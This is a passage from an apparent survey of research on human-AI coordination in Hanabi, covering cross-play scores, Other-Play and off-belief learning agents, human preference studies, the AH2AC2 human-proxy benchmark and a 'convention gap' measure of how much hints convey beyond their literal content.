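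Each of these four methods produced 12 agents, using four network designs with three random seeds each. Every pairing of agents from the same method then played 10,000 games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, while the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. Nobody could have identified the agents that work with strangers from their scores with copies of themselves.

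Card prediction alone raised cross-play scores slightly more than Other-Play alone. Hu and colleagues think this is because predicting cards encourages agents to act on the literal content of hints and on confident predictions. With SAD and Other-Play, agents with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other runs, but those with larger networks developed different strategies in different runs. Shuffling the colours does not rule out these differences if each strategy treats all colours alike.

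Later agents reached high cross-play scores by using the bonus for random choices that Forkel and colleagues studied. The bonus can help in Hanabi because hints, unlike the signals in the communication game, have literal content. With a small bonus, the Hanabi agents had the highest self-play scores and very low cross-play scores. Making the bonus five times as large lowered self-play scores slightly and raised cross-play scores nearly to the level of self-play. This was the best two-player cross-play score between runs that anyone had reported.

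In most such tests, all the agents come from one group's code, which might make them more alike than agents built by strangers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative game. They trained agents with 22 variants of the code and kept the 11 whose agents played well enough in self-play. Agents averaged 4.89 points when paired within a variant and 4.85 when paired across variants, so the code made no detectable difference. They did not repeat the experiment in Hanabi.

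### Deciphering hints from the partner's replies

To work out what their agents' hints meant, Hu and colleagues recorded 1,000 self-play games per agent and counted how often each action led to each reply. They plotted the results as a grid with a row for each hint and a column for each card position that the partner might play or discard. If a hint of one colour usually leads the partner to discard its first card, the cell for that pair stands out.

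Under plain SAD, the agent with the best cross-play score used a hint of the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. The partner it scored worst with interpreted the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. A person could learn either rule from a short table, but would not guess it.

The best agent trained with SAD and Other-Play gave colour hints mainly to tell its partner to save a card, or to prepare for a rank hint that would make clear which card it meant. Hu and colleagues, who had played with this agent, said that experienced players don't usually use colour hints this way but that the convention is easy to understand. The agent's worst partner was the one that used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

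The grids clearly reveal a convention in which the same hint always leads to the same reply. They are less useful when a hint's meaning depends on the situation, because each cell is an average over whole games. If a colour hint meant "play your first card" early in the game and "discard it" later, the grid would show two moderately common replies but not when each applies. A code like HatBot's, which depends on a sum, could leave a row with no visible pattern. A clear grid therefore shows that people could learn part of a convention, but an unclear one could mean either that the convention is complicated or that there isn't one.

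### Twenty people from a board game club

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who were familiar with Hanabi but not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and without any information about the agents. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so that neither agent benefited from easier deals.

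| | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.75 ± 1.23 | 9.15 ± 1.18 |
| Games in which the team lost its third life | 45% | 85% |

The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two. If neither agent had an advantage, a result this favourable to Other-Play would occur about four times in a thousand.

In this trial, teams kept their points when they lost their third life. Under the published rule, which gives those teams zero, the self-play agent's teams would have scored in only three of the 20 games. The maximum score is 25, so their average would have been at most 3 × 25 / 20 = 3.75. The same calculation gives at most 13.75 for the Other-Play agent's teams.

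Hu and colleagues had picked this self-play agent for its good cross-play. It averaged 23.99 points with a copy of itself and 20.99 with agents whose training differed only in the random numbers. Its score dropped by three points with those strangers and by almost 15 with people, so high cross-play between programs is not enough for an agent to work with people.

Some of the 15 points must be due to the people's own mistakes, but we can't tell how many because no two people played together in the trial. The 6.6-point difference between the agents is better evidence of how much conventions lower scores, since the same people played with both. But colour shuffling may not explain all of that difference, because the two agents came from different training set-ups.

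### SmartBot and Other-Play with 29 players

Scores alone don't measure what people think of an agent. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared the strongest learned and rule-based agents available to them, an Other-Play agent and SmartBot. Other-Play had the best cross-play score, and SmartBot had the best self-play score of any rule-based program. The researchers expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it.

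The 29 adult participants took part by video call. After an introduction to the rules and a practice game, each played three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers varied the order and did not tell participants which agent they were playing with. Each session lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours. Every participant received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50.

After each game, participants rated 12 statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", on a seven-point scale. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

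The agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71). Scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, which the researchers attributed to people learning as they played. The order of the agents varied, so this learning should not have favoured either one.

The lack of a significant difference does not establish that the agents were equally good partners. In the board game club trial, scores had a standard deviation of about 5.5 points (1.23 × √20). With similar variation and 87 games per agent, the standard error of the difference would be about

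5.5 × √(2/87) ≈ 0.8 points,

if all the games were independent. The study could therefore easily have missed a difference of one point, but would probably have detected one as large as the 6.6 points that Hu and colleagues found between their two agents.

In the direct comparison, people favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it more reliable, a better player and better at understanding the game. All seven results were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Opinion was split on the eighth question, about which agent demanded more mental effort.

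The ratings after individual games were less one-sided. Responses to "I do not trust the agent" did not differ significantly between the two agents, so the evidence about trust comes from the comparison at the end. The difference between the agents depended on the player's experience for five other statements, which covered whether the team was playing well, teamwork, comfort, and whether the player and the agent understood each other's intentions. The ten players who rated themselves as less experienced gave the agents similar marks. The 19 more experienced players rated SmartBot about as highly as the novices did, but Other-Play much lower.

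Some players preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far more points with Other-Play. Three participants scored 24 in a game with Other-Play, one point below the maximum of 25. The table gives their totals over three games, out of a possible 75, and those of the participant with the most points overall.

| Participant | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot, on a scale of 1 to 7 |
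|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | 6 |

These four are not a representative sample, but they show that people could dislike the agent even when the score was not low. Across all the games, the score correlated only weakly (about 0.28) with how people thought the team had played, and not significantly with how they rated the agent's own play.

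### Why the ratings differed when the scores did not

Both agents lose points with people, for different reasons. SmartBot interprets its partner's moves as if the partner followed SmartBot's own rules. According to Bard and colleagues, this can lead it to false or even impossible beliefs about its own cards when the partner plays differently. Other-Play assumes a partner with the same kind of training, so the two agents could get similar scores while making different kinds of error.

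A player's opinion of an agent depends on what happens after particular hints. SmartBot uses common human conventions, so an experienced player can usually see why it gave a hint and expect it to respond to hints in familiar ways. When the Other-Play agent failed to act on several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away", and saw no point in continuing to work with it. Other participants also gave up, and Siu and colleagues think this explains some of the low ratings for mental effort, because people who had stopped trying to understand the agent had less to think about.

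The team can still do well after such a misunderstanding. If a player hints at a playable card and the agent discards it, a second copy is often still in the deck. The team loses a hint token and a turn, regains a token from the discard, and may finish with the same score. But the player has learned that the agent may ignore a hint. Trust can fall this way while the score does not, although the researchers did not trace individual misunderstandings through the games.

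Siu and colleagues suggest that experience made this worse because experts decide partly by recognising familiar situations, and an agent that behaves unexpectedly takes that advantage away. They also point out that experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot but not with Other-Play. This is weak evidence because the correlations between experience and score, 0.25 and 0.19, are too close to tell apart in a study of this size. The experts' much lower ratings of Other-Play are stronger evidence.

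The mix of participants also affects how far the result applies. About two-thirds of them rated themselves as experienced, and the novices had no clear preference in the ratings after each game, so a study with mostly novices might have found a much smaller preference for SmartBot. The study relied on self-ratings because Hanabi scores depend so heavily on the partner that an individual's skill is hard to measure.

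The study used only one trained Other-Play agent, and other training runs can produce different habits. SmartBot is rule-based, but it also uses human conventions. WTFWThat is rule-based too, yet people would probably find its arithmetical code harder to understand than the Other-Play agent's play. The study is therefore evidence that people prefer SmartBot, the more familiar partner, to this particular Other-Play agent. It can't show that people prefer rule-based agents to learned ones in general.

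### A larger study of preferences

Four years later, much the same team ran a larger experiment, conducted online, with 241 participants and eight agents (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*). Five agents were learned: Other-Play, Any-Play and three versions of off-belief learning. The other three were the rule-based programs SmartBot and HolmesBot, and a program that moved at random.

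Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. The researchers left out the first game with each. They also had the agents play with each other, to see which measurements from games without people would predict people's preferences.

The score an agent and a person earned together only weakly predicted whether the person liked the agent. Self-play and cross-play scores were weak to moderate predictors. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were, how well it played with unrelated programs, and how often it made moves that were clearly good or bad given the information available to it.

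Clearly bad moves include discarding a card that the agent knows is playable and playing one that it knows is not. The researchers concluded that training should discourage moves that people may see as irrational. But clearly bad moves probably don't explain why the 2021 participants preferred SmartBot, because the two agents made them at almost the same total rate in games with other programs. The Other-Play agent discarded 0.1% of known playable cards and played 1.2% of known unplayable ones, compared with 0.4% and 0.8% for SmartBot. A move can also look irrational to a person who expects the agent to have understood a hint, even if the agent's literal information doesn't rule the move out.

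SmartBot also averaged only 10.4 points with the pool of unrelated programs, while Other-Play averaged 16.4. Flexibility with other programs therefore cannot explain the 2021 preference either. Familiar conventions remain a plausible explanation, but testing this directly would require two versions of one agent that differ only in their conventions.

In an earlier study, Liang and colleagues (2019) compared an agent that gave hints with an implied meaning, as people do, to one that just tried to minimise its partner's uncertainty. According to *The Convention Gap* (2026), which summarises their 246 completed surveys, 41% of the participants who played with the first agent thought it was human, compared with 24% for the second. This doesn't show that the first agent's partners trusted it more or scored more points.

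*More than Task Performance* (Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers need criteria beyond the score if they want AI agents to be teammates and not just tools. One criterion it proposes is perceived cooperativity, or how cooperative the agent seems to its partner.

### Stand-ins for human players

Trials with people are slow and hard to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in their 2025 benchmark, the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2), by pairing agents with "human proxies", which are programs trained to play like people.

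The training data came from hanab.live, a website for Hanabi players, and included 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. All the players used the H-Group conventions, a large collection of techniques that players pick up gradually and combine in different ways. A network first learned to imitate the players' moves. It then improved through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitation. Training minimised

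(1 − λ) × (self-play loss) + λ × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the imitation's choices and the new network's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The imitation stayed fixed throughout, unlike the comparison policy in Lockhart and colleagues' bridge search.

When paired with copies of themselves, the two-player agents trained only by imitation lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player agents in 76% and 66%. After the second stage, all four proxies lost all their lives in less than 0.5% of games. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points in self-play.

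The researchers checked that the proxies still played like people. On human games left out of training, the two-player proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, which was 3 and 8 percentage points below the imitations. The person's move was among their top four choices 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints roughly as often as people did and knew roughly as much about the cards they played. But the researchers had not yet tested the proxies with people, which they call the ultimate validation.

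To enter the benchmark, researchers register an agent, which then plays 1,000 games with the proxies over the internet. Researchers may train their agents on 3,079 of the human games, but they have no access to the proxies themselves. A team that loses its third life scores zero. The table shows the results published in June 2025.

| Agent | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
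|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Trained to partner an imitation of people | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Trained to partner many self-play agents | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Imitation, then self-play with a penalty | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
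| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| *Human proxies with each other* | *22.76* | *23* | *20.86* | *21* |

The best two-player agent, trained with off-belief learning, used no human data. This method trains an agent to interpret past moves as if a fixed policy had made them. The first such policy uses no conventions, so the agent starts from the literal content of the hints and builds further inferences on it. Paired with the proxies, it scored 7.1 points more than Other-Play and only 1.7 points less than the proxies scored with each other. An agent can apparently be a good partner for people without having seen them play, as long as it starts from what the hints literally establish.

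Other-Play's median score of 19 is far above its mean of 13.91, so its results were either good or very bad. If the games it did not lose averaged about 20 points, it lost about 30% of its games. This resembles the board game club trial, in which the Other-Play agent's teams lost 45% of their games. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the agents came from different training runs and the club members were not trained in the H-Group conventions.

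Training an agent to partner an imitation of people, as Lockhart and colleagues did in bridge, worked well for two players. The agent scored 19.41 points using the released games, and a version that used the full collection scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies themselves. Practising with 36 self-play agents and their earlier versions was much less effective. Varied partners are of limited use if none of them plays like the people the agent will meet.

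The benchmark also measures how well agents predict human moves, and the results show that prediction and cooperation are different skills. The two-player imitation had the lowest prediction error but scored only 2.12 points. The agent trained to play with an imitation predicted human moves poorly but came second on score. It had learned to respond well to human moves, which did not require choosing the same moves itself.

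The released games may have made learning from people harder. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) notes that the release includes only games in which the team scored at least 13 and did not lose all its lives. The completed two-player games in the release average 23.45 points, compared with 18.52 in another collection from the same website. An agent trained only on such games sees few examples of how people recover after things go wrong.

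The proxies also limit what the benchmark can measure. They represent players who use one family of conventions, so a low score with them does not prove that an agent would fail with beginners. An agent's score with the proxies may predict its score with people, but it doesn't measure whether people would trust the agent or want to play with it again. An agent could do well on the benchmark and still get ratings as poor as those experienced players gave Other-Play.

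### Language models as partners

DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, led the three-player results in AH2AC2. Giving it a description of the H-Group conventions raised its two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91 but made little difference with three players. Each average comes from only 100 games because the model was expensive to run.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) compared the self-play scores of several language models with the scores from 80,699 games that people had recorded on BoardGameGeek. The best models, o3 and Grok-3-mini, scored at roughly the 25th percentile of the human games. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

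The models in this comparison played with copies of themselves, so the results do not show how well they would play with a person. Language models are trained on text about human conventions, which might make their hints easier to follow than those of a self-play agent. But in Hayler and colleagues' cat-and-dog game, two models disagreed even with each other about the light. Researchers would need to run a study like the one from 2021 with current models to find out whether people can follow a language model's hints and whether they trust it.

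## The convention gap: measuring meaning beyond the literal hint

A low score or a poor rating can reveal a misunderstanding between a person and a Hanabi agent, but not which hints caused it. In 2026, Makoto Fukushima of the Honda Research Institute led two studies that looked for conventions in individual plays. *The Convention Gap*, from September, introduced a measure of how much better players choose their cards than the literal content of the hints would predict. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, from October, used the measure to compare people and agents in particular situations.

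### Predicted and observed failures

A player who plays a card is betting that it fits on the stacks. The hints received so far and the cards in view determine how likely the bet is to fail if the hints mean only what they literally establish. Over a large number of plays, the convention gap is

average predicted failure rate − observed failure rate,

in percentage points. If a group's plays should fail 30% of the time and only 5% do, its gap is +25 points.

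In the researchers' worked example, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card can be played if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. The player can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile.

| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies in view | Copies unseen | Fits? |
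|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight unseen copies fit, so the predicted failure rate is 5/8. One successful play of this kind could be luck. If players make hundreds of such plays and nearly all succeed, they must be getting information that the count leaves out.

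This simple count works only because no hint has given any information about the player's other cards. If hints had identified another card in the hand as the last unseen red 2, the played card could not be a red 2. The researchers therefore count every possible hand, not just every possible card.

They proved that, over enough games, the gap must be zero when three things are true:

- The shuffle is fair.
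- The player uses only the record of the game.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what the game then reveals.

A partner meets the last condition by picking one of the player's cards at random and tossing a coin to decide whether to name its colour or its rank. Every deal that fits the record then had the same chance of producing it, so counting deals gives the true probability. A partner who prefers to point at playable cards breaks the condition, because a hinted card is more likely to be playable than the count gives. In simulations with partners that met the condition, the gap over 2.06 million plays was −0.01 points.

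The gap can be zero even when hints carry more than their literal meaning. An agent that plays only cards certain to fit has a predicted failure rate of zero and never fails, so its gap is zero whatever its partner's hints convey.

### Human pairs, mixed pairs and rule-based agents

The human pairs came from 425 two-player games on hanab.live in February 2026, after the researchers removed plays by known and suspected bots. They also took about 2,000 games between people and agents from an earlier experiment, and simulated 4,900 games among seven rule-based agents.

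| Who played the card | Plays | Predicted failure | Observed failure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People with human partners often passed over the card that was safest on the literal reading of the hints. If they had played that card each time, 15.6% of their plays would have failed instead of 5.3%. The cards they chose instead looked riskier but failed less often, which is hard to explain unless they inferred more from the hints than the literal meaning.

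Most of the gap in human pairs came from cards that a single hint had pointed at. These cards made up 65% of plays and failed 5.5% of the time, compared with a predicted 41.1%. Cards that two or more hints had pointed at had a predicted failure rate of only 3.3%, so conventions could not lower it much further. A team has few hints to give, and conventions apparently let people play a card after one hint when they would need two if they relied on literal content alone.

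The figure for rule-based agents mostly reflects their caution. The card was certain to fit in 82% of their plays, and four of the seven agents played only when it was certain. The slightly negative total comes from an agent called Flawed, which plays a card if it has at least a 25% chance of fitting. The result shows that these agents seldom took a risk because of a hint, but it doesn't show that their hints were uninformative.

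### Three AI partners

The mixed games came from a 2017 experiment by Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, reported in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*. Each game paired a person with one of three agents, chosen at random. All three play cards they know to be playable, but they use hints differently.

Outer, the baseline, hints about a playable card if it can tell the partner something new about it, and otherwise gives new information about a random card. Eger and colleagues explain why this can mislead a person. If a player holds four red cards, none of them playable, a hint identifying all four conveys a lot of information, but the player will probably conclude that one of them is playable.

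Their own agent, Intentional, tries to avoid this:

1. It decides what it wants the person to do with each card: play it, discard it or keep it.
2. For every possible hint, it predicts the person's response. It assumes that people play a card that a hint points at if the card might fit, and otherwise discard it if the team can spare it.
3. It rejects any hint that would prompt an unwanted play or discard, and gives the one that best serves its aims.

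A third agent, Full, chooses hints in the same way and also interprets the person's hints as requests to play or discard.

| AI partner | Predicted failure of the person's plays | Observed failure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

People took similar literal risks with all three agents, but their plays failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. The same people did better with Full, so a difference between groups of players cannot explain the difference in failures. All 22 participants who played at least three games with each of these two agents had a larger convention gap with Full than with Outer. Two participants supplied over half the plays, but leaving them out hardly changed the difference between the two agents.

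Taken literally, Outer's hints ruled out 39% of the remaining possibilities across the person's whole hand, compared with about 36% for the other agents' hints, although they ruled out less about the cards they pointed at. But when a person responded to a hint by playing a card, the play failed 31% of the time after a hint from Outer and about 8% of the time after one from Full or Intentional. People treated the hints as suggestions to act, but only Full and Intentional had chosen their hints for that purpose.

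A large gap does not guarantee a good score. If losing all three lives counts as zero, teams with Intentional averaged 12.1 points and teams with Full 7.2. Full acted on hints that left a card's identity uncertain, and 15.4% of its own plays failed.

A rewritten version of Full also played with language models in games that stopped after 30 rounds. Full's plays had a positive gap with all five models or settings, from +11.8 to +37.8 points, so the models' hints apparently conveyed more than their literal content. In 96% of its own plays, GPT-5.4 chose a card that was certain to fit, so we can infer little from its gap of +1.3 about how it interpreted Full's hints.

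### Off-belief learning

Ordinary self-play strengthens any shared meaning that raises the score, even one that began by accident. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) prevents this by fixing in advance how the agent interprets its partner's past actions.

Training starts from an old policy, which at the first level chooses every action at random. It then proceeds as follows:

1. A network learns to guess a player's hidden cards from what the player has seen, on the assumption that everyone has followed the old policy so far.
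2. When the new agent considers an action, the program draws a hand from these guesses and puts it in place of the real one.
3. It tries the action in this imagined game, where the partner replies with the new policy.
4. The agent learns the value of the action from the imagined result, not from what happened in the real game.

The value of an action a after a history h is therefore

the average, over deals drawn as if the old policy had produced h, of the score that follows if the player takes a and everyone then uses the new policy.

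A random player's hints are almost unrelated to which cards are useful, so the first-level agent learns to infer little from a hint beyond its literal content. It still learns to give helpful hints because it is trained as if its partner will use that content well in later turns. An agent trained only to play with a random partner would not learn to give helpful hints, because that partner would ignore the information.

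Hu and colleagues showed the difference in the original version of the cat-and-dog game, in which Alice can also quit for one point. Agents from ten separate self-play runs scored 10 with about half of the partners from other runs and lost 10 with the rest, because those partners had learned the opposite meaning for the light. Agents trained to play with a random partner quit. Off-belief agents gave up points to remove the barrier and scored 5 with partners from any run.

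They also proved that the old policy uniquely determines the new one, for a given setting of how random the new policy's choices are. At the last turn, the value of each action depends only on the beliefs, which the old policy has already fixed. Those values determine the new policy's last move, which determines the values one turn earlier, and so on back to the first turn. In self-play, the beliefs change along with the policy, so this reasoning has no fixed starting point.

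The first-level agent becomes the old policy for the second level. It tends to give hints that let its partner play a card, so the second-level agent can treat a hint as evidence that the card is useful. Each later level builds on the previous one in the same way. The table combines Hu and colleagues' scores in two-player Hanabi with the failure rates in *The Convention Gap*. Hu and colleagues released a fifth level but did not publish its scores.

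| Level | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Score with an imitation of people | Predicted failure | Observed failure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | – | – | – | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

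Agents at the first level score almost 21 points with hardly any conventions. Agents at higher levels play cards that look riskier when hints are read literally, yet their plays fail less often. The September study measured these gaps with only one trained agent per level, but in the October study the order from level 2 to level 5 was the same in all five sets of agents.

Higher levels of off-belief learning still commit an agent to particular meanings. Hu and colleagues paired agents from different levels with two unfamiliar agents, one that mainly used rank hints to mean "play this card" and one that used colour hints. From level 2 to level 4, the score with the colour-hinting agent rose from 18.74 to 21.78, while the score with the rank-hinting agent fell from 15.99 to 14.46. Separate runs of off-belief learning agree on a convention, but an unfamiliar partner may have learned a different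 one that works equally well.

Agents at different levels can also misinterpret each other's hints. When level 1 gave a colour hint and level 5 played the card at once, the play failed 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% when level 5 had a copy of itself as partner. Level 5 was acting on an implication that level 1's hints did not reliably carry. Together they averaged 19.33 points, fewer than the 21.09 that level 1 averaged with a copy of itself in the same tests. Levels 2 to 5 worked well together, probably because each level's conventions largely include those of the level below.

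### Where human and agent conventions agree

The October study sorted plays by what had happened to the card beforehand. The first five rows of the table cover every play. The last two include only plays that followed a hint to a different card, so they overlap with the first five.

| Card played | People: share of plays | People: gap | Level 5: share of plays | Level 5: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
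| Partner has just named its colour | 29.0% | +40.9 | 40.4% | +40.3 |
| Partner has just named its rank | 24.5% | +20.1 | 24.3% | +11.9 |
| Hinted earlier | 41.1% | +16.8 | 33.7% | +6.4 |
| Newest card, never hinted | 2.9% | +48.8 | 0.8% | +23.5 |
| Older card, never hinted | 2.5% | +43.2 | 0.7% | +18.3 |
| Colour hint has just pointed at another card | 2.6% | +61.3 | 0.3% | +13.7 |
| Rank hint has just pointed at another card | 1.3% | +41.1 | 0.2% | +10.3 |

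People and level 5 agree most closely on what to do after a colour hint. Level 5's plays after such a hint were predicted to fail 41.1% of the time but failed only 0.8% of the time. These plays account for about three-quarters of its total gap, and the same situation accounts for about 45% of the gap in human pairs. Much of what the agent has learned is therefore close to a simple rule that anyone could follow, which is to play a card when your partner names its colour.

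Finer categories reveal more of the agent's habits. A decision tree that classified each play using at most four yes-or-no questions explained 57% of the variation in how far level 5's plays departed from the literal prediction. The most important question was whether the player knew the card only by its colour. Short descriptions can therefore capture much of where the agent's conventions operate, although the tree does not predict which card the agent will play.

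The researchers also compared people with each level across 21 narrower situations. The average difference between people's gap and the level's gap was 19.0 points at level 1 and 10.2 at level 2. Without the 11 situations in which people's gap was above that of every level, the difference was 15.9 points at level 1 and 4.1 at level 2, and level 5 was not significantly closer to people than level 2. The researchers describe the remaining situations as shared conventions, but excluding those in which people differed from every level was bound to make people and the levels look more alike.

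People and agents also rely on conventions at similar times. The gap is largest in the middle of the game, at 39 points for people and 37 for level 5. In the first five turns, it is 18 points for people but 7 for level 5, and people's gap is also higher late in the game.

Greater skill does not explain people's larger gap, because these human pairs scored an average of 18.5 points, counting zero when they lost all their lives, while Level 5 averages about 24 with a copy of itself. A second collection of human games, released with AH2AC2, showed a similar gap of +27.6 points and a very similar pattern across situations.

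### Indirect hints

People and agents differ most clearly in what the October study calls indirect reference, where a hint points at one card and leads the partner to play another. In 193 cases, a person played a never-hinted card immediately after a colour hint to a different card. If the hints had carried only their literal meaning, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Level 5 played an unhinted card after any hint to another card only 55 times in 1,000 games, and its gap of +2.5 points was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

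The researchers connect these plays with the finesse. H-Group's *The Finesse*, part of a guide used on the website, tells a player who receives this signal to play the leftmost card that no hint has touched. This fits rank hints. If a partner gives a rank hint on a red 3 while the red stack is at 1, the untouched card may be the missing red 2. It cannot explain a colour hint in a two-player game, because a red hint would also have touched the red 2. Some experienced players separately agree that a colour hint on one card means the partner should play a different, untouched card, but the game records do not show what each pair had agreed.

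Off-belief learning may have no way to discover such a signal. If the old policy never points at one card to get another played, the new agent has no reason to interpret a hint that way, and neither does the agent at the next level. Intentional has a similar limitation by design. Eger and colleagues assumed people would act only on the cards a hint pointed at, since using the hint to ask for a different card would be ambiguous.

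When people with AI partners played cards that no hint had pointed at, the plays failed 84% of the time, against the 72% predicted from the hints' literal meaning. In human pairs, such plays failed 22% of the time, against a predicted 69%. The teams with AI partners probably did worse than predicted because a partner that tends to point at playable cards leaves the less useful ones without hints. Some of the people on these teams may have thought they had received an indirect hint, but others may have been guessing.

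Imitating people does not necessarily reproduce their indirect hints either. The researchers trained a network on 1,700 human games and tested it with level 5 as its partner. The network learned to play cards after colour hints, with a gap of +59.9 points in the most common such situation. On plays that followed a colour hint to another card, its gap was −5.7, compared with +61.3 for people. It had also learned to play its newest card without any hint having touched it, but not when to do so, and 95.5% of these plays failed. More data might help, since an imitation of level 5 became more faithful with more games. AH2AC2's proxies learned from far more human games and then had further training, but the researchers did not test whether they use indirect hints.

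### Blocking conventions

A large gap in some situation does not show how many points the convention is worth, so the researchers measured this by stopping level 5 from making certain plays. Whenever it chose a blocked play, it had to take its next-best action instead. They used the same 1,000 decks with and without each block, and did not retrain the agent.

The researchers first prevented both players from playing a card immediately after a partner named its colour. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The players often waited a turn and then played the card, so the hint kept its meaning and the team lost time. When the researchers banned playing any card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points and the gap shrank to +3.5.

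They then blocked the eight narrower categories that contributed most to the gap, one at a time. Blocking any frequent play disrupts the game, so they also blocked plays at random, at matching rates. Blocking the largest category lowered the score by 0.39 points, while random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27. The 0.12-point difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

Blocking all eight categories together lowered the score by 1.84 points, compared with a total of 0.77 when the reductions from blocking each category separately are added up. When only one category was blocked, the players could usually act on the same information in another way, for example by playing the card later. Blocking all eight removed many of these alternatives. Testing a program's conventions one by one can therefore make each seem unimportant even when the team depends on them as a group.

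These losses are for agents that could not adapt, and retrained agents might lose less by finding other signals. The researchers could not run the same test on indirect hints because the agents use them too rarely.

### Limits of the measure

A positive gap is evidence that a partner's choices conveyed more than their literal content, but it does not prove that the players shared a convention. In one simulation, a rule-based agent gave hints about playable cards, and its partner always played the newest card that the last hint had touched. Their gap was +15.5 points, although neither agent reasoned about the other or adapted to it. A player who understands the partner's intentions could also produce the same gap as one who has only noticed that hinted cards tend to succeed. In the public games, people might also have communicated through chat or through how long they took to move.

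The human pairs are not typical players, because their community publishes and teaches a set of conventions. Even pairs with almost no recorded history together had a gap of +22.1 points, and they probably already shared much of the system. Less formal groups use some of the same ideas. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, recalls casual players at a summer maths camp who already had a form of blind play like the finesse, but no one has measured how well such groups use it. The comparison between human pairs and people with AI partners also draws on two websites and two sets of players, so the difference of about 10 points does not isolate the effect of an AI partner.

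Neither study reports a gap for an agent trained by ordinary self-play, because the agents tested were rule-based programs, off-belief learners, language models and imitations of other players. A self-play agent would probably have a large gap with a copy of itself, but the size alone would not show whether its conventions were simple or complicated. Sorting its plays by situation would help more. If a few readable categories explained most of the gap, as they did for level 5, a person might be able to learn the conventions. If the categories explained little, the agent might be using a code that is hard to describe, or the researchers might have chosen the wrong categories.

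## Extracting rules from a bridge program

The decision tree for level 5 identified the situations in which a Hanabi agent relied on conventions, but it did not predict which card the agent would play. In *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model* (2020), Ventos, Braun and colleagues at the French company NukkAI tried to go further in bridge by stating a program's decisions as rules that a player could apply at the table. They start from a black box, a program whose workings people cannot readily follow, then collect its decisions and learn a separate, readable set of rules from them. Unlike GIB's hand-written rules, which help to choose its bids, the learned rules only describe decisions the program has already made.

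Part of NukkAI's motivation was that players have to explain their bids. In *The Game of Bridge*, Legras, Rouveirol and Ventos gave this duty as one reason programs had not yet mastered the game. They had used similar methods to learn whether a player with a borderline hand should bid.
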